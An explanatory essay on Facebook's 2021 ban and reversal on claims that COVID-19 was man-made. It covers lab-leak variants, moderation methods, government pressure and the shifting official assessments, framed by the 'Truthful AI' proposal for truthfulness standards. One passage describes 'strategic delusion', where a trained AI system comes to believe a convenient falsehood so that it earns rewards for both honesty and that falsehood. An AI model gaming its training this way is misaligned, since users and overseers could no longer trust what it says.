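# The COVID-19 Origin Reversal and Truthfulness Standards for AI

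## Background: the origin question and the idea of a truthfulness standard

In February 2021 Facebook began removing posts that called COVID-19 man-made, and on 26 May it stopped. *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed* (Rosen, 2020), a company post that Facebook kept updating during the pandemic, cited ongoing investigations into the origin of the disease and advice from public health experts.

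SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, was first detected in Wuhan, China, in December 2019, and nobody has yet established how it first reached people. Twenty-three former members of an advisory group to the World Health Organization (WHO) wrote in *COVID’s origins*, published in Nature, that most of the peer-reviewed evidence points to an animal source, but that it is not yet certain when, where or how the virus entered the human population. In July, Carlson (2026) reported in *Animal spillover?* that the release of the pandemic diaries of Anthony Fauci, a leading US health official at the time, had revived the debate.

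The reversal also bears on a proposal from the same year. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) argued in *Truthful AI* that AI systems, which may come to hold personal conversations with millions of people, should meet explicit standards of truthfulness. Such a standard requires someone to decide what is true, which Facebook had just tried to do on a very large scale for an unsettled question.

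### What "lab leak" can mean

People use "lab leak" for several stories that have little in common beyond a scientist's involvement.

In the simplest research-related scenario, nobody alters the virus. A researcher catches it while sampling bats in a cave, or a colleague catches it later from material in the laboratory, and carries it into the city. Casadevall, Weiss and Imperiale (2021), in *Can Science Help Resolve the Controversy*, show how little separates this from ordinary zoonotic spillover, the passage of a virus from an animal to a human, directly or through an intermediate host. They classify an infection caught in a cave only by why the person was there. It is spillover if a hobby caver breathes in the virus, and research-related if the visitor was collecting samples for a laboratory.

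In the second story, researchers changed a virus, by editing its genome or by passing it repeatedly through cells or animals, and then accidentally lost control of it. Laboratories do such work for ordinary scientific reasons, such as learning what a bat virus needs to infect human cells. In the third, somebody built the virus as a weapon.

The lab-leak hypothesis, as used here, is the claim that the virus first infected people through a research accident, whether the virus was natural or altered. The man-made claim is narrower because it requires that somebody engineered or manufactured the virus. Facebook's rule named only the man-made claim, so, read literally, it did not cover a researcher who caught a natural virus in a cave. But AFP's *Facebook reverses ban on content suggesting Covid-19 is man-made* (2021) described the old policy as a ban on suggestions that the virus "emerged from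 a laboratory", which is a much broader claim.

The difference matters because evidence against a weapon barely affects the possibility that a researcher was infected in a cave. William Schaffner, a professor of infectious diseases at Vanderbilt University, argued in National Geographic's *Wuhan Institute of Virology* that a useful weapon has to spare the side that releases it, while this virus spreads to everyone, including that side. That is a good reason to doubt that anybody would build it deliberately, but not that somebody caught it by mistake, since an accident doesn't require a motive.

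Genetic evidence is similar in some respects. In the first weeks of the pandemic, Liu, Saif and colleagues (2020) rejected the claim that the virus was engineered, in *No credible evidence supporting claims of the laboratory engineering of SARS-CoV-2*. If they were right, the genome shows no sign of engineering. That finding is equally likely whether the virus passed from an animal to a market trader or from a bat to a graduate student swabbing it, so it cannot help anyone choose between those origins.

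Genomic evidence has more bearing on the possibility that a laboratory grew a natural virus, which then escaped. *A Critical Analysis of the Evidence for the SARS-CoV-2 Origin Hypotheses* relies on the expectation that growing a virus in the laboratory leaves signatures in its genome. A sample that nobody had grown would probably contain little virus and be handled little, so the chance of catching anything from it would be very low. If that reasoning holds, a genome without such signatures counts against an escape from the laboratory bench, but not against an infection in the field.

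Susan Weiss, a coronavirus researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, for example, keeps these claims apart. She co-wrote the 2020 paper against engineering, and she told FactCheck.org, for *The Facts* (2021), that she was completely confident nobody had engineered the virus. Two months later, without contradicting herself, she signed the editorial with Casadevall and Imperiale, which favours an animal source but treats the escape of a natural virus from a laboratory as an open question.

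US intelligence agencies reached a similar conclusion. In the *Unclassified Summary of Assessment on COVID-19 Origins*, issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, they judged that the virus was not developed as a weapon. Most also judged, with low confidence, that it had not been genetically engineered, while two thought there was too little evidence to decide. All of them considered a laboratory-associated incident plausible. The WHO advisory group's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025) made the same distinction, listing deliberate manipulation and accidental infection as separate hypotheses. It found no scientific evidence that favoured manipulation over natural evolution. It could neither rule out nor prove an accident, in the field or in a laboratory, without records that the group had requested from China.

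Treating the different laboratory-origin claims as one leads to opposite errors. Casadevall and colleagues recall that in mid-2020 scientists tended to regard a laboratory origin as something like a conspiracy theory, mainly because discussion then centered on a deliberately engineered virus. More modest claims were dismissed along with that one. The Diplomat's *The COVID-19 Lab Leak Origin Theory* (2025) argues that some proponents make the opposite mistake, combining arguments for incompatible scenarios as though each strengthened the others. That criticism of the arguments seems right, since a supposed trace of genetic editing doesn't support the theory that a field worker caught a natural virus, and if anything counts against it. But the probabilities of incompatible scenarios do add up, so a person can reasonably give more credence to the claim that some research accident occurred than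 to any particular accident scenario.

### Removal, labelling and demotion

A platform can act against a post without deleting it. Rosen and Lyons (2019), in *Remove, Reduce, Inform*, describe the approach Facebook had followed since 2016. Facebook deletes content that breaks its rules, limits the spread of troublesome content that doesn't, and gives people extra information about what they are looking at. These measures are usually called removal, demotion and labelling.

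During the pandemic, demotion and labelling generally went together. According to Facebook's *How We're Tackling Misinformation Across Our Apps* (2021), a post that an outside fact-checker rated false reached fewer people and carried a warning. The company removed only what it considered the most serious misinformation, including false claims about COVID-19 and vaccines.

For many readers, a warning may have had nearly the same effect as removal. Facebook reported that 95% of the time, people shown a warning screen did not click through it. But someone who doubts the verdict can still open a labelled post, follow its links and argue with it, which they can't do with a deleted post.

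A single fact-check can also lead to warnings on thousands of posts. Rosen reported that in April 2020, Facebook put warnings on about 50 million pieces of content based on about 7,500 fact-checking articles, an average of nearly 6,700 warnings per article. This was possible because software looks for copies of a story once a fact-checker has rated it. According to *Our approach to misinformation* from Meta, Facebook's parent company, users now supply the added context in the United States, while elsewhere a fact-checker's rating can still lead to demotion.

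Facebook drew up a list of claims after consulting health organisations, including the WHO, rather than researching the virus itself. Moderators then only had to check whether a post made a claim on the list. A rule like this depends on an authoritative source, meaning a body whose statements count as settling what is true.

It makes sense for a social media company with no authority in virology to defer to the WHO, which has a good deal. But the company's rule can then be no more accurate or up to date than its source, and if the source makes a mistake, the platform repeats it millions of times. The arrangement also works best when official bodies agree, and they disagree about the origin of COVID-19. The WHO's advisers favour an animal source, while the White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a laboratory leak as the true origin.

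### Truthfulness, honesty and negligence

Evans and colleagues define a truthfulness standard as a set of criteria for how truthful an AI system is, especially criteria that set a minimum. The minimum can rise as the technology improves, and it can differ by field. A system giving legal information, for example, might face a stricter minimum than one recommending television programmes. They deliberately keep the target narrow, so a system must avoid stating falsehoods but almost never has to volunteer anything and may always stay silent.

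The standard also disregards what the system believes, and this separates truthfulness from honesty. Evans and colleagues put the distinction in logical form, along with a third property that connects the two. For any statement S:

- A system is truthful if, whenever it states S, S is true.
- It is honest if, whenever it states S, it believes S.
- It is undeluded if, whenever it believes S, S is true.

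A system that is both honest and undeluded is therefore truthful, but honesty alone doesn't guarantee that what a system says is true. Suppose SARS-CoV-2 came from an animal. A chatbot that believes the virus came from a laboratory accident is honest when it tells a user so, but its statement is false. If it still believes this but tells the user that the virus came from an animal, it is truthful in that instance but dishonest.

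Evans and colleagues prefer truthfulness to honesty as a standard for mostly practical reasons. It is hard to establish what an arbitrary AI system believes, or whether "belief" is even the right word for what goes on inside it. A developer who wanted to evade an honesty rule could build a system too opaque to check. And if training rewards a system both for honesty and for stating a convenient falsehood, the system can earn both rewards by coming to believe the falsehood, a problem they call strategic delusion.

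Checking statements against the world avoids these troubles, but it requires the checker to know the truth, and no checker knows the origin of COVID-19. Evans and colleagues therefore propose a looser test, which does not require knowing that a statement is false. They call a statement a negligent falsehood if it is unacceptably likely to be false and an AI system could feasibly have recognised this, given the information it had and the abilities of AI at the time. Why the system made the statement is irrelevant. The acceptable risk of error depends on the subject and on how much confidence the statement conveys.

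Under this definition, a later discovery cannot make a careful statement negligent. If all the evidence available in 2020 had pointed to one origin, a system that said so would not have been negligent, whatever investigators later found.

The evaluator is the person, body or process that applies the test. Evans and colleagues suggest several forms, including a small group of experts, a dispersed crowd like the editors of Wikipedia, and a prediction market, in which people bet on what will prove true. AI systems could do some of the evaluation. An evaluator might certify a system before its release, or rule on complaints about particular statements afterwards. It could take its verdicts from an authoritative source, as Facebook did, or weigh the evidence itself.

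### Premature consensus

Either kind of evaluator will probably look to expert agreement, and usually it should. But agreement is less reliable when the consensus is premature, meaning that experts reached it, or only appeared to reach it, before the evidence could support it. Evans and colleagues have a closely related worry about their own proposal. They write that every mechanism for judging truth will make errors, and that a mechanism that becomes an official arbiter could entrench them. Political interests might capture it for censorship or propaganda, but errors could also become entrenched by accident.

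For much of the pandemic's first year, according to Casadevall and colleagues, scientific opinion favoured an animal source, and most discussion of a laboratory escape came from people outside science. The WHO's advisers still think an animal source is the best-supported explanation. Even if they are right and the early consensus was correct, it was premature, because the evidence in 2020 did not justify treating the question as settled.

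A rule about truth can fail by enforcing a false claim or by closing an open question. Closing an open question is a fault even when the enforced answer later proves correct, because it discourages the inquiry needed to find out. Some of Facebook's removals clearly did neither. For example, the company deleted posts saying that drinking bleach cures the virus, a false claim that needed no further investigation.

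Facebook's verdict on the man-made claim has not been proved false, since the WHO's advisers still found no scientific support for that claim in 2025. The more serious charge is that the company treated an unfinished inquiry as finished. How far that charge holds depends partly on whether it was still an open question at the time that the virus had been engineered, or only that an accident had involved a natural virus, and on whether moderators and users could distinguish the two claims.

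There are three proposals for how a truthfulness standard for AI should handle cases like this one. One is that evaluators should enforce no verdict while a question is open. Another is that they should defer to expert bodies and revise their verdicts when those bodies do. The third is that they should judge how confidently a system makes a claim, so that it may present a disputed origin story as a possibility but not as a fact.

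## What the platforms removed and how they reversed

### The first rules, in early 2020

For the first year of the pandemic, Facebook had no rule against claiming that the virus was man-made, although people made that claim from the start. In a request for policy advice, Meta (2022) said that the team it assembled in January 2020 to monitor the outbreak saw a significant amount of content about the virus's origins. But under the policy that the company adopted on 28 January, it would remove a claim during a public health emergency if leading health organisations or local health authorities said that the claim was false and could contribute directly to a risk of imminent physical harm.

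Health experts gave the company a list of falsehoods to worry about: fake cures, reasons to avoid treatment, bad advice on prevention, and wrong information about health services or where the disease had spread. Origin claims don't fit easily on that list, because believing that a laboratory made the virus doesn't keep someone from taking the usual precautions, as trusting a fake cure might.

Claims about the virus's origin could still reach Facebook's outside fact-checkers. In January 2020, users posted claims that a laboratory had created and patented the virus, that the virus was not new, and that someone had planned the pandemic. Science Feedback, a fact-checking organisation, rated these claims inaccurate, explaining that the patents covered older coronaviruses and that genomic analysis pointed to a natural origin.

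Facebook also labelled at least one article about a possible lab leak. In February 2020 the New York Post ran a column by Steven Mosher, president of the Population Research Institute, on whether the virus had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. According to Fox Business' *New House GOP Wuhan lab report discredits Facebook 'fact checkers'*, Facebook put a "False Information" notice over shares of the column. Facebook did this almost a year before it wrote any rule about the virus's origin.

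It is hard to say how much such a notice suppressed an article. Facebook's early figures suggested that few people looked past a warning, but later figures differed between Facebook and Instagram. In *Policy advisory opinion 2022-01, Removal of COVID-19 misinformation* (2023), the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, reported that 10% of Facebook users and 43% of Instagram users uncovered posts hidden behind a warning screen in the 90 days before 9 December 2022.

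Twitter's best-known early action was against Zero Hedge, a financial blog. Twitter banned its account early in 2020 after the blog published an article linking a scientist in Wuhan to the outbreak. Axios' *Resurgence of "conspiracy theories" humbles misinformation police* counts the ban among the platforms' troubles over COVID origins. The Daily Tribune's *Twitter restores account of financial market website Zero Hedge* gives the reason as a breach of the "platform manipulation policy", while Bloomberg's *Twitter Restores Zero Hedge Account After Admitting Error* refers to rules against harassment. Neither reason concerns the virus's origin or whether the article was true. Twitter restored the account on appeal in June 2020 and admitted an error. In May, it had already said that it would at least label disputed tweets about the virus, including tweets about where it came from.

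### Facebook's rule of February 2021

On 8 February 2021 Facebook added the claim that COVID-19 was man-made, which it had previously left to fact-checkers, to its list of claims to delete. Rosen, the company's vice president for integrity, wrote that, after consulting the WHO and others, Facebook would remove additional "debunked claims about the coronavirus and vaccines". He gave four examples: that COVID-19 is "man-made or manufactured", that vaccines don't work, that they are toxic or cause autism, and that catching the disease is safer than getting the vaccine. Facebook already prohibited all of these claims in advertisements.

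Facebook and Instagram could also remove pages, groups and accounts that repeatedly shared claims on the list. When a group's administrators or members had broken the COVID-19 rules, Facebook temporarily required some administrators to approve every post in the group. The Oversight Board also describes a strike system that excluded offending pages and groups from recommendations and stopped them from earning money. After enough strikes, visitors to the page or group also saw a pop-up saying that it had shared misinformation.

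Some news coverage repeated Facebook's verdict as fact. Michigan Public (2021) reported that the new list included posts "falsely claiming the virus is man-made or manufactured", without attributing the word "falsely" to Facebook or to anyone Facebook had consulted.

Facebook staff later concluded that the man-made claim had never qualified for removal. *Index of Exhibits* (2023), a court filing that reproduces internal Facebook emails, includes an exchange from 14 July 2021 between Nick Clegg, Facebook's head of global affairs, and an employee whose name the filing redacts. The employee told Clegg that Facebook had removed four claims that several fact-checkers had rated false, even though it had no assessment of the harm they did, and that "we shouldn't have done it." One was the man-made claim, and the other three concerned whether the virus was new or patented.

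Facebook's own test for removal required a claim to be both false and dangerous. To count as dangerous, the claim had to contribute directly to imminent physical harm in the judgement of health authorities, and according to the email, nobody had obtained that judgement. Origin stories were arguably dangerous in less direct ways. Asian Americans Advancing Justice, for instance, told the Oversight Board that people had scapegoated Asian Americans for bringing the virus to the United States. But the test did not cover indirect harm, so even if the man-made claim was certainly false, the appropriate response under Facebook's existing system was a label and demotion.

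The email also gives a different basis for the verdict from the one Facebook gave the public. Rosen's announcement mentioned consultations with health organisations, while the employee mentioned fact-checkers. Both may be accurate, since Facebook could have used fact-checkers' ratings to draw up a list of claims and then asked the WHO about it. The Oversight Board saw samples of Meta's correspondence with one health authority and found that the company usually worked in roughly that way. Meta itself picked out a claim circulating on its platforms and asked the authority whether it was false and harmful.

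### Did platforms ban the lab leak?

Facebook's rule banned claims that COVID-19 was man-made, but the episode is usually summarized as platforms banning the lab-leak theory. Axios, for example, wrote that Facebook had for months banned posts promoting the "lab leak" theory. The Times of Israel's headline, *Facebook reverses ban on posts claiming COVID-19 was lab-made*, was closer to the rule, but "lab-made" is still easy to misread. Vice reported the change more carefully in May 2021, writing that Facebook would allow people to claim that the virus was man-made, as well as to raise the possibility of a leak from the Wuhan laboratory.

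Vice's distinction fits Facebook's written rule, which named only the claim that the virus was man-made. The company also made exceptions that should have protected much of the discussion. According to the Oversight Board, Meta allowed posts that speculated, asked questions or expressed uncertainty, such as "Do vaccines cause autism?" If that exception already applied in early 2021, users could have asked whether the virus was engineered, but could not have asserted that it was.

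Facebook's own staff described the policy less precisely. *The Censorship-Industrial Complex* (2024), a report by the Republican majority staff of the House Judiciary Committee, quotes an email from early June 2021 to Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive. The email describes Facebook as having started to remove the "Wuhan lab leak theory" that February. If the people responsible for the policy used this broad name, moderators may have applied the policy broadly too. Software also did much of the enforcement. Meta told the Oversight Board that it had trained classifiers, programs that sort posts automatically, to find likely violations in 19 languages. A classifier could easily confuse "engineered in a laboratory" with "escaped from a laboratory" because the phrases are similar.

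No one outside the company knows whether moderators and software often did so. The Board observed that Meta should know which of its rules had led to too many or too few removals, but Meta has published no figures on this for the claim that the virus was man-made. Its public list of banned claims had no change log showing when the company had added, edited or dropped a claim.

The common summary is wrong about Facebook's written rule, but it may be partly right about what happened to people who posted about a laboratory accident. Facebook put a warning over Mosher's column, and it may have deleted other posts about an accident by applying the rule more broadly than its wording allowed.

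The summary is even less accurate for the other large platforms. Twitter's stated policy was to label disputed tweets. YouTube said in May 2021 that claims of this kind did not violate its rules because "there has not been consensus" on where the virus came from. Facebook had access to the same science but applied a different test, and was willing to act against a claim once fact-checkers and health bodies had rejected it. YouTube made its statement after the public debate had already shifted, and the statement doesn't establish that YouTube had never removed a video about the virus's origin.

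### The reversal of 26 May 2021

Facebook's ban on the man-made claim lasted 107 days. In his notice of the change, Rosen referred to investigations and expert advice, but he did not name the experts or cite a finding about the virus. He also did not mention restoring the deleted posts or cancelling the penalties that had followed.

The timing suggests that Facebook was responding to a change in the claim's official standing. Fortune (2021) reported that the announcement came as President Biden ordered US intelligence agencies to investigate the virus's origin, in a week when questions about it had become more prominent. The Columbia Journalism Review notes that the wave of commentary at the time did not rest on new proof that the virus had come from a laboratory. The claim had undergone a status change, which is a shift in how officials or scientists rate a claim, here from "debunked" to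 "unresolved".

The company's internal explanation was much the same. According to the House Judiciary Committee, staff told Zuckerberg in the June email that Facebook had dropped the rule because renewed debate meant the issue was no longer settled. They called the need to reverse course "ultimately a bad outcome". They also said they were working to move every claim removed solely because it had been repeatedly fact-checked back to "reduce & inform", the company's term for demotion and labelling.

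When the employee wrote to Clegg on 14 July, seven weeks after the reversal, Facebook was only then moving the three related claims about a new or patented virus off the removal list. A claim that somebody patented the virus before the pandemic usually implies that somebody made it. So for those seven weeks, users could say that the virus was man-made, but they risked having their posts deleted if they added that its makers held a patent.

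The man-made claim did not become immune from moderation either. Under the February announcement, fact-checkers could still review posts that broke no removal rule.

### What the totals count

In July 2022, Meta (2022) reported that it had removed more than 25 million pieces of content worldwide under all its COVID-19 rules since the start of the pandemic. The Oversight Board gives a figure of 27 million for Facebook and Instagram between March 2020 and July 2022. Meta restored 1.3 million of those, or about 5%, after appeals. This percentage doesn't measure how often Meta removed content in error, because users did not appeal every removal and Meta reviewed appeals only when it had the capacity.

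Twitter's numbers are much smaller. It reported suspending more than 11,000 accounts and removing nearly 100,000 pieces of content under its COVID-19 policy between January 2020 and September 2022.

None of these figures isolates claims about the virus's origin, so nobody outside the companies knows how many such posts they removed. The totals are a poor guide even to the order of magnitude, because Facebook enforced its ban on the man-made claim for only about an eighth of the period that the Board's figure covers, alongside dozens of other rules about masks, cures and vaccines. By mid-2022 Meta's list contained 80 claims, and the man-made claim was not one of them. Meta had also placed warnings on more than 195 million pieces of COVID-related content by June 2022, but did not publish how many concerned the origin.

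The figure of 25 or 27 million covers all removals under the COVID-19 programme, including posts that recommended drinking bleach, but some critics of the removals cite it as the scale of the suppression.

### Corrections by fact-checkers and newspapers

Organisations whose verdicts had supported the early treatment of origin claims also revised some of those verdicts in 2021. The most prominent case was a February 2020 Washington Post article about Tom Cotton, a Republican senator from Arkansas. According to Reason (2021), the original headline said that Cotton kept repeating a conspiracy theory "that was already debunked". The newspaper changed the description to a fringe theory that scientists had disputed. This wording would also have been accurate in 2020, when scientists were disputing the theory, without committing the newspaper to a view on whether the theory was true. Reason also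 criticises Politico, which had written that the rumour was "easily debunked within three minutes", for misrepresenting Cotton's claim.

In September 2020 PolitiFact, a US fact-checking site, gave its lowest rating, "Pants on Fire", to the virologist Li-Meng Yan's claim that the virus was man-made, the same narrow claim that Facebook's rule named. In May 2021 PolitiFact withdrew the rating pending a more thorough review, without issuing a new one, saying that more people now disputed its sources' assertion that nobody could have manipulated the virus.

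Science Feedback added a note dated 7 July 2021 to its review of claims that the virus was patented, planned and man-made, but it kept the rating "inaccurate". That rating is defensible for the claims as a group, because the patents covered other viruses and new doubt about a laboratory accident didn't change that. But a single rating for several claims becomes awkward when one is less certain than the rest, since a reader can't tell from "inaccurate" how firmly the reviewers rejected each claim.

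### How much the government had to do with it

Clegg had started the exchange in July 2021 by asking why the company had removed the man-made claim instead of demoting or labelling it. Soave (2023) quoted his question in *Biden White House Pressured Facebook To Censor Lab Leak Posts* when the emails became public. The employee answered that Facebook had been "under pressure from the administration and others to do more", and that removing the claim was part of the resulting package. According to the June email to Zuckerberg, the February rule was also a response to public pressure and "tense conversations" with the new administration. Zuckerberg replied that the company would often regret compromising its standards under pressure from an administration "in either direction".

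At least some of the evidence on government pressure concerns origin claims. It is good evidence that staff remembered such pressure as a reason for the rule, but much weaker evidence that anyone in government asked Facebook to remove posts about the origin. Even the House Judiciary Committee, which is highly critical of the White House, describes the origin rule as pre-emptive. By its account, Facebook did not know exactly what would satisfy the administration, so it removed more than it needed to, and it later became clear that officials cared mainly about vaccines.

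The dates support that narrower reading. Facebook announced the rule 19 days after Biden took office and emailed the White House about it the same day. Rob Flaherty, the White House's digital director, wrote back questioning whether the company would follow through. Officials gave Facebook what its staff called "tough feedback" at a meeting on 23 February, and the angriest exchanges documented by the committee came in March, April and July. A company briefing mentions a year of earlier conversations with Biden's campaign and transition team, but most of the documented pressure came after the rule, and most of it was about vaccine posts.

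The committee also suggests that Facebook lifted the ban because it had realised the White House's priority was vaccines. But the June email, as the committee quotes it, gives the renewed debate as the reason, which doesn't require inferring what Facebook thought officials wanted.

The "others" in the employee's answer probably matter too. *Index of Exhibits* reproduces a memo that Facebook staff drafted for Zuckerberg in April 2021 about posts that discouraged vaccination. The staff named both the press and the White House as sources of pressure, and wrote that the WHO thought Facebook's policies were not comprehensive enough and wanted it to remove much more. While Facebook was consulting the WHO about which claims were false, the WHO was urging it to remove more content, and this pressure was also about confidence in vaccines.

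In August 2024 Zuckerberg wrote to Jim Jordan, the committee's chairman, that senior officials had repeatedly pressed the company in 2021 to censor some COVID-19 content, including humour and satire. He called the pressure wrong but said the decisions had been the company's own. The letter did not mention claims about the virus's origin.

The courts never settled whether the pressure was unlawful. Missouri, Louisiana and several individuals sued federal officials for allegedly coercing platforms into removing lawful speech. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the plaintiffs lacked standing, meaning they had not shown the kind of injury that would entitle them to sue. The Louisiana Attorney General stresses the dissent, in which Justices Alito, Thomas and Gorsuch described a "far-reaching and widespread censorship campaign".

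The parties settled in March 2026. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)*, the consent decree bars the Surgeon General, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the federal cybersecurity agency from coercing social media companies into removing content. Particle News reports that the decree lasts ten years, protects only the individual plaintiffs and officials of the two states, and includes no admission of wrongdoing. The Louisiana Attorney General says the decree ends the litigation. In May the Justice Department (2026) announced a settlement in *Berenson v. Biden*, a related suit by a writer Twitter had banned over a post about vaccines.

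### How the rules ended

By then the platforms had abandoned most of these rules. Twitter stopped enforcing its COVID-19 policy in November 2022, soon after Elon Musk bought the company. Meta took longer, and in 2022 it asked the Oversight Board whether to keep removing the 80 claims or rely on labels and demotion instead.

The Board answered in April 2023 that Meta should keep removing the claims as long as the WHO considered COVID-19 a global emergency, but should begin to reassess each one. It noted that Meta had already had to change its position on at least two claims, about the virus's origin and its death rate. Yet the company had not asked the health authorities whether they still stood by their verdicts on the remaining 80.

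Two weeks after the Board's opinion, the WHO declared the global emergency over. Meta explained in *Oversight Board Selects a PAO on the Removal of COVID-19 Misinformation* that its criteria for removing such claims on a large scale no longer applied. Engadget's *Meta rolls back COVID-19 misinformation rules in many countries* reported that the rules would no longer be in effect globally. Because Facebook had written the requirement of an emergency into its policy in January 2020, the end of the emergency stopped the removals in many countries at once, whether or not a claim was false.

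YouTube retired its last separate COVID-19 rules in December 2024. In September 2025, its parent company, Alphabet, told the House Judiciary Committee that it would give creators banned under those rules a chance to return. Meta has replaced fact-checkers' ratings with users' notes in the United States, so a post there that calls the virus man-made no longer risks even the label that Facebook put on Mosher's column in 2020.

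## How the official assessments moved and what the evidence supports

Facebook dropped its ban on claims that the virus was man-made when the official standing of those claims changed, and the standing of the wider lab-leak hypothesis kept changing for years afterwards. In 2020 the best-known scientific statements almost completely dismissed a laboratory origin, and by 2026 official bodies openly contradicted one another about it. Nobody has yet made public evidence that would settle the question, such as an infected market animal or a laboratory's record of the virus from before the outbreak.

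### Who said what, and with what confidence

The first influential statements came from scientists. In February 2020, 27 scientists signed a letter in The Lancet condemning "conspiracy theories" about an unnatural origin. Peter Daszak, whose organisation EcoHealth Alliance had worked with the Wuhan Institute of Virology on bat coronaviruses, helped organise the letter. A month later, five scientists published "The Proximal Origin of SARS-CoV-2" in Nature Medicine. They argued that the virus was not a laboratory construct and said they did not believe any laboratory scenario was plausible.

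Official inquiries came later. A joint team of international and Chinese experts reported in March 2021. That July the WHO set up a standing panel, the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens (SAGO), which met 52 times before WHO (2025) released the panel's conclusions. In the United States, the National Intelligence Council, part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), gathers the intelligence agencies' separate views, and ODNI publishes them. ODNI's *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*, the director's most recent statement, is very different in kind from the earlier ones.

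| Date | Who | Judgement | Confidence expressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | 27 scientists, letter in The Lancet | Natural origin | No level given, no doubt expressed |
| March 2020 | "The Proximal Origin of SARS-CoV-2" | Natural origin; no laboratory scenario plausible | No level given, little doubt expressed |
| March 2021 | WHO-China joint team | Spillover through an intermediate host "likely to very likely"; laboratory incident "extremely unlikely" | Ranking by likelihood only |
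| May 2021 | 18 scientists, letter in Science | Both origins still viable; call for a proper inquiry | No verdict |
| August 2021 | US intelligence review, published by ODNI | Four agencies and the council: animal. One agency, the FBI: laboratory. Three: undecided | Low for animal, moderate for laboratory |
| February 2023 | Energy Department (in press reports) and the FBI's director | Laboratory | Low (Energy), moderate (FBI) |
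| January 2025 | CIA | Research-related origin more likely; both plausible | Low |
| March 2025 | Germany's foreign intelligence service (in press reports of a 2020 assessment) | Laboratory | 80–95% probability |
| April 2025 | The White House | Laboratory leak is the "true origins" | Stated as fact |
| June 2025 | SAGO | Animal source best supported; origin inconclusive | All hypotheses open |
| June 2026 | ODNI, under Tulsi Gabbard | Research that Fauci funded in Wuhan "sparked COVID" | Stated as fact |

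The U.S. Intelligence Community attached a lexicon to its 2021 assessment to explain the technical sense in which analysts use certain words. A word like "likely" gives the direction and strength of a judgement, while the confidence level describes the information behind it, so "low confidence" does not mean "probably not". Analysts have low confidence when their information is sparse, poorly corroborated or from doubtful sources, and moderate confidence when it is credible and plausible but not solid enough for high confidence.

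The CIA judged a research-related origin more likely, but with low confidence, so one good new source could reverse its judgment. An agency that leans the other way with low confidence may barely disagree with the CIA. The German figure is a probability, so it can't be placed on the same scale as the American confidence levels.

Counting agencies is also a poor way to weigh the evidence. The agencies read much of the same intelligence, so four agencies reaching the same conclusion do not amount to four independent findings.

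SAGO and the intelligence agencies worked from partly different material. SAGO considered published intelligence reports but had no access to the underlying ones, so it could not check the grounds for any agency's conclusion. *Assessment on COVID-19 Origins*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, reports that the WHO had already noted after the 2021 review that the US agencies had not shared their information with it. SAGO, which favours an animal source, and the CIA, which leans towards a laboratory, may therefore both have reasoned well from the material they had.

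### The evidence for an animal source

The main evidence for spillover is the location of the earliest known cases. Two studies published in Science in 2022 mapped them, and Carlson describes the result as a bull's-eye centred on the Huanan Seafood Market in Wuhan. The researchers argue that if the outbreak had begun at the laboratory, cases should have spread outwards from there. Michael Worobey, an evolutionary biologist who worked on both studies, put the chance of such a coincidence at 1 in 10,000.

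A 2024 study in Cell found genetic traces of the virus and of wild animals that can catch it in the same small area of the market. That is what one would expect if infected animals had been on sale there, but it doesn't establish that any of those animals carried the virus.

The first SARS virus reached people through the wildlife trade, and Jonathan Pekar, Worobey and others argue that SARS-CoV-2 did too. In their account, which Ara summarises, each virus passed from bats to wild mammals in southwest China, and traders then carried infected animals hundreds of miles to city markets. This would explain how SARS-CoV-2 could emerge in Wuhan, so far from its closest relatives. The virologist Rasmussen goes further in *Five Reasons Why It Still Wasn't a Lab Leak* and calls the evidence incompatible with every laboratory hypothesis proposed so far, though she accepts that the evidence is incomplete.

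"Incompatible" seems too strong, because the map of early cases depends on which cases doctors found. If they looked first among people connected with the market, the centre of the mapped cases would shift towards it. A market can also amplify an outbreak that began elsewhere. Weissman (2026), in *Bayesian Comparison of Covid Origins Hypotheses*, points to Beijing's Xinfadi market, where the virus spread widely after the city had gone 56 days without local transmission.

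The largest gap in the evidence for a natural origin is the lack of an identified animal source. Chinese researchers tested more than 80,000 samples from wild and farmed animals without finding the virus, and none of the 457 animal samples from the Huanan market was positive. Scientists did identify intermediate hosts for the first SARS virus and for MERS, another coronavirus that spread from animals. The virologist Jesse Bloom also found that the amount of the virus's genetic material in market swabs did not correlate with the amount from the suspected host animals, while the amounts for four other coronaviruses did correlate with those from their hosts.

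Some of these negative results are weaker than they look. When US intelligence officials briefed Fauci in June 2021, he worried that Beijing's rapid clean-up of the market could have destroyed key evidence. If traders or officials removed the infected animals first, testing those that remained would reveal little. But the clean-up doesn't explain why wider testing of farms and wildlife also found nothing.

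### The evidence for a laboratory accident

The case for a laboratory accident starts with where the outbreak began. Wuhan has one of the world's leading centres of research on bat coronaviruses and is more than 1,000 kilometres from the region where the most relevant wild viruses circulate. Shi Zhengli, who led that research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, said at first that she had never expected such an outbreak in the city.

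Government scientists took the possibility of a lab accident seriously from early on. In May 2020, analysts at the US Energy Department's Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory listed four conditions for the release of a modified virus: access to a close relative of SARS-CoV-2, a system for altering coronaviruses, experiments with the human receptor that the virus uses, and safety failures. U.S. Right to Know's *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab’s conditions were ripe* reports that the analysts found all four at the Wuhan institute. They gave equal weight to the escape of a modified virus, the escape of a natural virus, and natural emergence. Their finding establishes that an accident was possible, but it isn't evidence that one happened.

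The most disputed biological clue is the furin cleavage site, a short stretch of the virus's spike protein that enzymes in human cells can cut, which helps the virus infect those cells. No other known virus in the same subgroup has one. In February 2021, the month in which Facebook banned claims that the virus was man-made, Segreto, Deigin and colleagues (2021) argued in *An open debate on SARS-CoV-2's proximal origin is long overdue* that human insertion explained the site more simply than natural evolution did. They also thought the virus was unusually well adapted to humans from its first recorded cases.

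An intelligence analyst had made the opposing argument in a March 2020 email released by ODNI (2026). The analyst wrote that coronaviruses infecting the same animal can exchange genetic material, and that bat coronaviruses from the same region carry the same amino acid sequence. The analyst conceded that the site looked consistent with laboratory work, but advised colleagues to set "a very high threshold" for accepting that explanation.

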